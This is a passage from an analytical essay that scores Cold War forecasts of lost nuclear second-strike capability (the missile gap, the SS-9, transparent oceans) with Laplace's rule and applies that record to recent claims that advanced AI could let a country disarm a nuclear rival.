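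*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) contains the American intelligence agencies' 1960 forecasts of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have ready on launchers. The estimates that replaced them come from two NIEs: the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and its *National Intelligence Estimate* of October 1963.

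| | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 | 200 |
| CIA forecast | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force forecast | 200 | 700 |
| Later estimate of the actual force | 10 to 25 (September 1961) | 105 to 120 (October 1963) |

Even the lowest forecast for 1961 was at least double the actual number, and the Air Force's was 8 to 20 times too high. The agencies also disagreed about the existing force, with estimates for mid-1961 that ran from "a few" to 125, according to a 1961 memorandum published by the State Department. An official CIA history (1975) describes the missile gap as an "information gap of major proportions", which spies, intercepted communications and photography closed in late 1961.

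After overestimating the Soviet missile force, the agencies underestimated it. In April 1989 CIA analysts reviewed the agency's past forecasts in a paper in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. They found that their predecessors had taken seriously Khrushchev's boast that missiles would be "turned out like sausages", had lowered their forecasts once photographs showed few missiles, and had then missed the huge build-up of the mid-1960s. Podvig's figures show at least 1,254 Soviet ICBMs in 1970. The Soviet Union eventually passed the Air Force's figure of 700, but only after the United States had put its own missiles into silos and submarines.

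### The American advantage of the early 1960s

Judging by the same numbers, the United States seems to have been closer to primacy than the Soviet Union was. In September 1961, the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, so it had little that could quickly hit American cities. Two years later, only about 20 of its launchers were hardened silos. American officials were also considering how they might use their bombers in a war over Berlin. In September 1961, the White House sent a study called *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* to General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

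A first strike would still have been risky. If an attack had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of 25 launchers, the chance of destroying them all would be about 28 percent. Soviet bombers and submarines would have added to the danger. The NIE that sharply cut the ICBM estimate also confirmed the estimate of Soviet medium-range missiles, which could reach Western Europe.

Whether this counts as a success depends on the definition of primacy. The United States might have been able to disarm the Soviet long-range force, which would meet the looser definition that Lieber and Press sometimes used, but it probably couldn't have prevented a devastating attack on its allies. Counting this as a successful forecast would also be odd, because the best-known American warnings of the time were about Soviet superiority.

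### The SS-9 in 1969

Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defense secretary, warned in 1969 that the Soviet Union might be seeking the ability to strike first. His main evidence was the SS-9, a very large ICBM that might threaten Minuteman silos. In a paper defending the proposed Safeguard missile defense system, he wrote that the Soviet Union would probably have about 400 SS-9s by the mid-1970s. The CIA's *Defense Department 'White Paper' on the Safeguard ABM System*, a review of his paper, noted that this figure was at the high end of the official range.

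Laird added that the Soviet Union could have 2,500 ICBMs of all types by the mid-1970s if it kept deploying them at the rate of 1967–68. According to the CIA's *'White Paper' Statement by the Secretary of Defense*, the agency supplied this figure after Laird asked it for projections on 20 April 1969. The figure cannot have prompted the decision to build Safeguard. According to a memorandum by Laird's deputy, Packard (1970), Nixon had already announced the system on 14 March, and one of its aims was to protect land-based retaliatory forces.

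*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* lists a peak of 286 SS-9s in 1973–74. By 1976 the Soviet Union had 326 heavy missiles, counting both the SS-9 and its replacement, the SS-18. It then had 1,416 ICBMs in total, not counting some older types, or little more than half of Laird's 2,500. Arms control doesn't fully explain the shortfall, because growth had already slowed to 54 missiles between 1970 and 1971, before the first SALT agreement of 1972. Laird's figure of 2,500 is the clearest example of a snapshot treated as a trend, though he presented it as conditional.

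### Transparent oceans

The next worry was that the Soviet Union would learn to find American missile submarines from aircraft or space. A submerged submarine disturbs the layers of water around it, which can slightly alter the waves on the surface. A synthetic aperture radar might in principle detect these changes, because it combines many looks at the same patch of sea as it passes overhead into a much more detailed image than a single look would give.

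*The U.S. Submarine Fleet* (Fossedal 1985), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, collected several predictions of this kind. Lowell Wood, a researcher at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, expected submarines to become visible possibly by 1990 and probably by 1995. The physicist Robert Jastrow thought it "a question of when, not if".

Fossedal argued that false alarms would hardly matter. If the radar reported ten false submarines for every real one, he wrote, the attacker would need perhaps 300 warheads instead of 60. But by his own assumption there would be eleven times as many places to hit, so the attacker would need about 660. The Soviet Union might still have been able to spare that many, but the corrected figure shows how quickly false alarms increase the number of warheads needed.

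The official estimates were more careful. The CIA estimate for 1982–92 reported growing concern about Soviet detection research. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1985) expressed concern about an "energetic" Soviet effort but saw no realistic possibility that it would reliably monitor American missile submarines in the open ocean in the 1990s. It gave a low-to-moderate probability that the Soviets might have a system by the mid-1990s for a much easier task, detecting American attack submarines as they approached the Soviet bastions. Two years later, an estimate released by the CIA moved even that possibility to about 2005.

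Fossedal reported that Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, had answered "No" when a senator asked whether American policy should assume that the submarines were relatively safe. That was sensible advice for a planner, but not a prediction that the submarines would be found. Chelimsky, who later had access to classified test results, found that submerged American submarines were even harder to detect than generally understood, and that no current or foreseeable technology would change this. She also found that officials had often used the supposed danger to justify new missiles and bombers as a hedge.

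### The calculation

None of the three main forecasts led to the loss of a second-strike capability, with some doubt about China. It would be rash to conclude that the probability is zero, just as nobody should call a coin two-headed after three heads. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to handle this. It starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, and then updates on the cases. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the probability of success in the next case is:

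(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With no successes, this becomes 1 ÷ (n + 2).

| Cases counted | Successes | Probability for the next case | 95 percent chance that the true rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three main forecasts | 0 | 1/5, or 20% | 53% |
| All seven cases | 0 | 1/9, or 11% | 31% |
| All seven, counting the early 1960s as a success | 1 | 2/9, or 22% | 47% |

Reclassifying one disputed case doubles the estimate based on seven cases. The starting assumption matters almost as much. Laplace's rule in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Another common method adds half of each, which lowers the estimate from 20 to 12.5 percent with three cases and from 11 to about 6 percent with seven.

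The definition of success matters even more. The Yankee submarines, the Soviet ICBMs of 1961 and the Russian silos of 2006 were all highly vulnerable. If success means that one important part of a nuclear force becomes vulnerable, at least three of the seven cases count, and Laplace's rule gives 44 percent. Relying on a single type of weapon therefore looks risky. But all parts of a large force have rarely, if ever, become vulnerable at the same time.

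### Forecasts that ran early

The CIA's 1989 review covers many more forecasts than these seven, and it shows that the errors were not random. Of 17 Soviet weapons that analysts had expected to enter service since 1970, ten arrived later than forecast, six arrived on time and one arrived earlier. If errors in each direction had been equally likely and independent, at least ten of the eleven wrong forecasts would have given too early a date only about 0.6 percent of the time. The same agencies made the forecasts with similar methods, so the errors were probably not independent and may reflect a shared bias.

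Analysts also expected the Soviet Union to replace old weapons faster than it did. In 1975 they forecast that it would replace over 90 percent of its long-range missiles and bombers by 1985, but it replaced less than 60 percent. According to the CIA review, every NIE from 1974 to 1986 overestimated the pace of replacement, even in the projections that assumed a low level of Soviet effort. A range of high and low forecasts does little to prevent error if all of them share the same mistaken assumption.

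The reviewers gave several reasons. Analysts had misunderstood what the Soviet military wanted, some programmes ran into expensive technical trouble, and the Soviet Union slowed others to stay within arms control limits. Analysts had also used the rapid build-up of the late 1960s as a guide to later deployment, as Laird did when he forecast 2,500 missiles, but the Soviet Union never came close to that pace again.

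Some errors understated the threat. Analysts expected about half as many warheads on each Soviet submarine missile as the Soviet Union eventually deployed. This offset their overestimate of how fast new missiles would arrive, so for a while their totals looked accurate. An internal review of February 1976, reprinted in the same CIA collection, found that forecasts of the threat to Minuteman had also erred in both directions. Analysts had expected accurate Soviet missiles too soon but had underestimated the number of warheads and the weight the missiles could carry.

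So the review is better evidence for moving a forecast's date back than for dismissing the forecast. It is less relevant to the window of vulnerability, where the largest error concerned the accuracy of missiles already in testing. The reviewers advised comparing each new projection with all those of the previous ten years, because small annual corrections can hide a long run of errors in the same direction. Anyone who had followed that advice on ocean surveillance would have noticed that the forecast date slipped by ten years between 1985 and 1987.

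### Warnings that may have prevented what they predicted

The Security Resources Panel had said that SAC would be vulnerable "under present programs", and it proposed changing them. It wanted perhaps 500 bombers ready to take off within the available warning time, better radar, more airfields and blast-resistant aircraft shelters. It also wanted to speed up the Polaris missile submarine and raise the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. If a government takes such advice and the disaster doesn't happen, the warning may still have been right.

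This defence works only if the threat would have appeared without the response, and if the response came in time to stop it. The missile gap does not meet the first condition, because the Soviet Union had too few ICBMs in 1961 to destroy the bomber force, whatever the United States had done with its airfields. The defence also fits the window of vulnerability poorly. The MX did nothing to make American silos safer, and the forecast failed mainly because it was wrong about the accuracy of Soviet missiles.

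The Soviet submarine case fits much better, since longer-range missiles and bastions removed most of the danger that Yankee-class submarines had faced. The Soviet response to accurate American missiles followed the same pattern. In a December 1988 estimate released by the CIA, analysts predicted that Soviet silos would become increasingly vulnerable and that mobile platforms would make up well over half of the deployed Soviet force by the late 1990s.

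In the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff argues that Soviet plans were "at least in part reactive", so American assessments, and the policies based on them, helped shape the threat that analysts were trying to measure. He thinks the analysts rarely allowed for this. A warning can therefore make things worse, as the warning about a window of vulnerability did by helping to produce American missiles that threatened Soviet silos.

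The base rate reflects these responses, so it is a reasonable guide to how likely a country is to lose its second-strike capability if it reacts roughly as past governments did. It probably underestimates the chance for a country that ignores the warning, can't afford to respond or has too little time.

### How much the number can bear

Counting seven cases is generous because some of them overlap. The missile gap and the American advantage of the early 1960s both concerned the same small Soviet force. The SS-9 scare and the window of vulnerability both concerned Soviet ICBMs and American silos, and the two submarine cases both depended on finding boats at sea. Counting each pair as one case and adding the 2006 thesis leaves four cases. Laplace's rule then gives a base rate of 17 percent with no successes and 33 percent with one.

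The choice of cases is also biased towards failed forecasts. Warnings that led to expensive weapons attracted critics, audits and historians, whose scrutiny exposed many mistakes. An advantage that a country held without much public argument is easier to overlook. In March 1969 Nixon asked his advisers how long the United States would have a credible first-strike capability against China. According to the minutes in Foreign Relations, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it would last through the 1970s, and Laird thought it would last into the 1980s. If that counts as a correct forecast of primacy, along with the early 1960s case, there are two successes in eight cases and the estimate rises to 30 percent.

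Both of those possible successes involved a rival with few or no long-range missiles, so they are weak evidence that new technology could defeat a large and varied force. They do suggest that the size and age of the target's arsenal are a better guide to whether a forecast will come true than an average across all the cases.

No war has tested any of the scores. Milne calculated in 2017 that the United States and China were mutually vulnerable, but that under some conditions the United States might still reduce the damage it suffered. A different assumption about where China's mobile missiles were on a given day could change the result, and no outsider can check that assumption.

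Secrecy can also hide a success for decades. Until the US Navy released its report on Batfish, an outsider scoring the submarine case might have dismissed the Soviet fear as groundless.

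## What the record implies for claims about artificial general intelligence

Since 2024 several writers on AI have made predictions that resemble the 2006 primacy thesis. They expect AI to speed up military research so much that a country with a large enough lead could find and destroy nuclear weapons that are safe today. None of the older forecasts involved a technology that might accelerate research itself, so their base rate can only be a starting point. The older cases are more useful as a guide to the work needed to turn a technical advance into a disarming strike.

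### The claims and their dates

The earliest and boldest claim comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would probably let a country destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively. He thought a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance", and that a lead of months might be enough if AI improved very quickly. He predicted AGI by 2027 but gave no date for the ability to disarm a rival.

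AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario from April 2025, is more precise about AI and more cautious about nuclear weapons. In it, a fictional American company has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027, and one that far outperforms people at every cognitive task by December. In August, the story's American defence officials ask "What if AI undermines nuclear deterrence?", which is not a forecast that deterrence will fail in 2027.

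*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed technical case. It argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth, which would make several enormous projects affordable at once. Pimpale's longer analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a country would need two to five years to get from a sufficient AI lead to a disarming capability. His argument assumes AI workers that can do most programming and routine office work around the clock, but it doesn't require superintelligence.

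Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI in *AI and International Security*, imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. The following decade would then bring a century's worth of advances, while the US Navy was still introducing submarines it had planned when it expected slower progress. They offer this as an illustration and don't predict when it might happen.

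Other writers expect deterrence to be harder to break. In a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*), Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Lalwani, who worked on technology policy at the White House, said they expect deterrence largely to hold, though very rapid AI progress could change that. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, call it "far from obvious" that AGI could disable a nuclear arsenal. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, argues that a first strike would probably remain too risky, but that nuclear countries without their own AI would eventually lose their deterrent anyway.

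### Which conditions would AI meet?

To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker has to find its weapons, destroy them in time, stop any that survive, and be confident beforehand that all of this will work. The claims address some of these conditions more fully than others.

| Condition | How AI might meet it | What the attacker would have to build |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines and mobile launchers | Better sensors and analysis (Aschenbrenner, Pimpale) | Radar and laser satellites, underwater drones |
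| Destroy them and the silos | More accurate missiles (Pimpale), swarms of tiny drones (Aschenbrenner) | New guidance systems, millions of drones |
| Strike before the rival launches | Cyber attacks that delay or confuse its warning system (Pimpale) | Perhaps only software, plus faster-arriving missiles |
| Stop the survivors | Much cheaper interceptors (Aschenbrenner, Pimpale) | Up to about 100,000 interceptors in orbit |
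| Be confident beforehand | Missile defence to cover mistakes (Pimpale) | A defence that has passed realistic tests |

Submarines are the hardest target. Pimpale proposes radar satellites that would look for the faint wakes submarines leave on the surface, and laser satellites that could see up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The same radar idea led some American scientists in the 1980s to expect transparent oceans by 1995. Pimpale adds continuous coverage and a way to keep tracking a submarine after the first sighting, both of which the old idea lacked, but the proposal still depends on a signal that appears only under certain conditions.

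Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the physics of detecting submarines is "brutal". Seawater blocks radar almost completely, only low-frequency sound travels far, and submarines are getting quieter while the oceans get noisier. AI could combine weak signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites better than people can, but it can't recover a signal that never reached a sensor. Better sensors would help more. Pruet and colleagues point to AI-assisted searches for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, but report no confirmed breakthroughs. Such superconductors could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea.

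The case that AI could help find mobile launchers is stronger, and Winter-Levy largely accepts it. The United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at recognising patterns in large amounts of data. Even a partial improvement could matter. If AI reduced the distance a launcher might have moved since its last sighting from ten kilometres to two, the area to attack would shrink by a factor of 25. The defender could respond with nets over roads, decoy vehicles or faster driving, none of which requires advanced technology.

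On missile defence, Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 percent. At that rate about three missiles would get through, which would do limited damage with conventional warheads but could destroy three cities with nuclear ones.

Space-based missile defense would also be difficult. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors, because the country striking first would have to spread them around the planet to have one in range. If the requirement grows in proportion to the number of missiles launched together from one area, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60. That might be enough to stop the missiles left after a successful first strike, but not a full Chinese field of 120 silo missiles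 that had launched in time. Stopping faster missiles would take many more interceptors per missile.

Pimpale argues that AI will make interceptors cheap. His evidence includes the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research makes up 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration and sales make up 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to producing and launching the hardware. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects some savings there, since a satellite component that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But even the research budgets include physical costs such as propellant and test facilities, so his figures support a large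 saving better than a tenfold one.

Attacks on command systems are the hardest to judge from outside. Winter-Levy thinks cyber operations are the most plausible way for AI to interfere with retaliation, though perhaps only by delaying it while the attacker hunts for the remaining weapons. Goldstein and Salib note that the weapons are not connected to networks, so an attacker would have to target the systems that transmit launch orders. Some countries have prepared for losing those systems. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for what to do if the government has been destroyed.

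### Why the older forecasts are a fair comparison

Most of these claims still depend on building hardware. A satellite network, a fleet of underwater drones and thousands of interceptors need factories, launch sites and money, as the MX and the Soviet mobile missiles did. Even if an AI can design a system in an afternoon, building it may still take years, and a rival can watch much of the construction.

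The defender can also use AI. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that AI may improve military deception more than it improves surveillance, and so help preserve deterrence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his phrase for this, a "fog of war machine". A country could use AI to work out which decoys would fool an enemy's sensors, or to plan launcher movements the enemy could not predict. How far this helps depends on the country. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry. It describes Russia as more exposed in the long run, and the smaller nuclear powers as more exposed still.

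Aschenbrenner's main historical example fits the older record, perhaps more closely than he intended. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition lost 292 dead and Iraq between 20,000 and 50,000. But the same coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Superiority in conventional battle therefore doesn't ensure that an army can find the few weapons that would matter most in a nuclear war.

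The attacker's need for confidence has not changed either. Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that the AI had identified every decoy, and risk American cities on that judgment.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that nobody can test such a strike in advance. But parts of it could be tested. A navy could compare an AI's estimates of submarine positions with reports from its own trailing submarines, and it could check estimates of launcher positions against later photographs. Such tests might make leaders much more confident that they could find the weapons, but they could not show whether hundreds of attacks would succeed within minutes of one another against an enemy that had gone on alert.

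The comparison with older forecasts would be stronger if armed forces kept taking many years to turn AI-assisted designs into reliable equipment, if promising sensors failed against decoys in sea trials, or if Russia and China dispersed their forces before the United States completed a surveillance network.

### Where the comparison could fail

In the Cold War, Soviet submarines and silos were most vulnerable at different times, which gave the Soviet force some protection. AI could remove that protection by speeding up work on sensors, guidance and interceptors in the same few years. The defender would then have to fix weaknesses in every part of its force at once.

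AI may also differ from earlier military technologies in how fast it produces an advantage. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that those technologies arrived slowly enough for rivals to adapt, and asks what might have happened if the United States had acquired a fully developed ICBM in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. Winter-Levy agrees that what matters most is whether AI produces a military advantage faster than other countries can adapt. Pimpale goes further and expects the leading country to stay ahead, because its AI could find ways to defeat each new countermeasure faster than the defender could produce the next one. This is plausible for software and decoy recognition, but less so when the countermeasure is a tunnel and defeating it requires a new kind of weapon.

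The most worrying difference for a defender is that some advances might not be visible. Winter-Levy notes that if the United States got better at analysing the satellite images and radio signals it already collected, other countries might not know that anything had changed. Pruet and colleagues list a similar uncertainty: whether AI will make major scientific discoveries inside a data centre that outsiders can barely observe. Pimpale also considers a build-up in which an attacker hides orbital weapons among satellites that it presents as a data centre in space.

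The United States once had a secret advantage in tracking Soviet submarines, which the Soviet Navy learned about from a spy. An AI breakthrough might leak in the same way, but nobody can count on that happening in time.

Large, measured accelerations in unrelated fields of physical engineering, with working prototypes rather than papers, would strengthen the case that AI breaks the historical pattern. So would blind trials in which AI found launchers that experienced analysts had missed in old images. Outsiders might never see the results of such trials, so the first public sign could be indirect, such as a sudden change in how a rival moves its submarines or uses its radios.

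### Progress in software and progress at sea

Forecasts of AI itself now have a short track record. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), written by people who also wrote the AI 2027 scenario, compares the scenario with what happened in its first year. It finds that AI advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace on the quantities that could be measured.

If that pace had applied from April 2025 onwards, the March 2027 milestone for programming would move to about March 2028, and the December 2027 milestone for superintelligence to about May 2029. This conversion is rough because progress in the scenario accelerates once AI does most AI research, so an early delay might grow or shrink. A commenter on the AI Futures Project site, apparently a co-author, also argued that the grade may be too harsh, because nobody has measured well how much AI already speeds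 up research.

Events have so far moved at two-thirds of the speed AI 2027 predicted. That is fairly accurate compared with the prediction of a window of vulnerability, which arrived about ten years late, if it arrived at all. The slippage in AI 2027's dates is so far too small to be a good reason to dismiss it.

The record of Aschenbrenner's essays is similarly mixed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates three of his main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong one was that freely available AI models would fall behind. That error matters for the nuclear argument, which depends on one country having much better AI than its rivals. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, far less than the couple of years that Aschenbrenner thought would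 bring complete dominance.

These grades are weak evidence of how well AI can help find submarines. AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer within seconds, as it can with most programming tasks. METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its test could no longer reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours. Researchers working on ocean sensing have no such automatic check. They have to test sensors at sea in suitable weather, and the best test data come from foreign submarines whose crews are trying to avoid detection.

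AI 2027 illustrates the problem. In March 2027, its fictional company runs the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. Yet its progress in algorithms becomes only four times faster because of diminishing returns and other bottlenecks, even though experiments in this field run on computers.

Pimpale acknowledges the same limit and calls it Amdahl's law, its usual name in computing. Speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part takes. Suppose a ten-year sensing project has five years of analysis and design and five years of trials at sea. If AI makes the analysis and design ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half years. The whole project could go ten times faster, as in the OpenAI example, only if trials and other work that AI cannot accelerate took up no more than a tenth of the original time. AI might reduce the number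 of trials by improving simulations, but engineers would first have to check whether the simulations were accurate.

### A timing example

To get from a date for AGI to a date for the end of deterrence, a forecaster has to add the time needed for research, construction, deployment and testing. The next table starts from AI 2027's date for superintelligence, December 2027. The durations are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works, and nobody has good data on any of them.

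| Years needed for | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Construction | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Deployment | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Testing | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total | 2.5 | 8 | 18 |
| Attacker ready | mid-2030 | late 2035 | late 2045 |

Pimpale's two to five years is towards the fast end. For comparison, the Trump administration's estimate for building the Golden Dome missile defence was three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers generous. A government in a hurry might also start building before the research was complete, which would shorten the total time but increase the risk of building something that didn't work.

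The defender also needs time. In the example, quick measures such as sending more submarines to sea, dispersing launchers and putting up nets and decoys take one year. A new mobile missile force might take eight years, as the Soviet Topol did. In the first three rows below, the defender notices the threat when construction begins. In the last row, the attacker only improves its analysis of existing data, so it skips construction, and the defender takes three years to notice. All figures are years after superintelligence arrives.

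| Attacker's progress | Attacker ready | Defender's quick measures ready | Defender's new missile force ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Middle | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Slow | 18 | 7 | 14 |
| Fast and hidden | 1.5 | 4 | 11 |

If quick measures are enough, the defender is ready first in all three visible cases. If the defender needs a new missile force, the attacker has an advantage for six years in the fast case and two in the middle one. In the hidden case, the attacker has an advantage for two and a half years even if quick measures are enough.

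The date of superintelligence doesn't affect any of these gaps, because both sides' timelines start from it. If it arrived in 2029 instead of 2027, the danger would come two years later but be just as large, unless the defender used the extra time. A defender that had begun its new force three years before superintelligence arrived would close the gap in the middle case and cut it from six years to two and a half in the fast case. China and Russia already have some head start, because they are building new missiles and submarines.

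Quick measures can also be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib describe governments giving more people the authority to launch, or building systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly stops them. A weak country might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and wreck the climate, which no missile defence could prevent. Such measures might preserve deterrence within months, but they would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. A defender could also try to close the gap by sabotaging its rival's AI projects, but that might itself start a war.

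The four stages in the first table probably depend on a common cause, how good AI becomes at physical engineering. If so, multiplying their separate chances of going fast would make a sudden breakthrough look too unlikely. If each stage had a 60 percent chance, for example, multiplying would give about 13 percent. But suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes very good at physical engineering, in which case each stage has a 90 percent chance of going fast, and that otherwise each has a 30 percent chance. The average for each stage is still 60 percent, but the chance that all four go fast rises to about 33 percent. The same mistake of assuming independence made attacks on silos look too reliable when missiles shared a defect.

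### Questions to ask of a dated claim

Someone who reads that AI will end nuclear deterrence by a certain year can test the claim with a few questions.

- **What happens on that date?** It may be the arrival of AGI, the invention of a sensor, or the day a country could actually disarm a rival. Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 date the AI, while Pimpale also estimates the years that follow.
- **Whose weapons are at risk, and how many of them?** A method for finding Chinese launchers may do nothing against a Russian submarine under the ice. A claim about North Korea is much easier to defend than one about Russia.
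- **What would the attacker have to build, and could the defender see it?** If the answer is a hundred thousand satellites, the defender will have years of warning. If the answer is better software, it may have none.
- **What does the defender do in the meantime?** A forecast that improves only the attacker's forces repeats the error of 2006, when Lieber and Press expected China's arsenal to grow slowly.
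- **What has anyone measured outside a computer?** Detection ranges in sea trials, the price of a finished interceptor and the time from design to working prototype are all relevant. A programming score is relevant only to the first step.
- **How have the forecaster's earlier dates held up?** The AI Futures Project published its own grades, which makes its next forecast easier to adjust. Few of the people who warned about silos or transparent oceans did the same.
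- **How sure would a leader have to be?** An AI that gave a 95 percent chance of destroying every Russian weapon would be an astonishing technical achievement. It would also leave a one in twenty chance of retaliation, possibly from a submarine with dozens of warheads.
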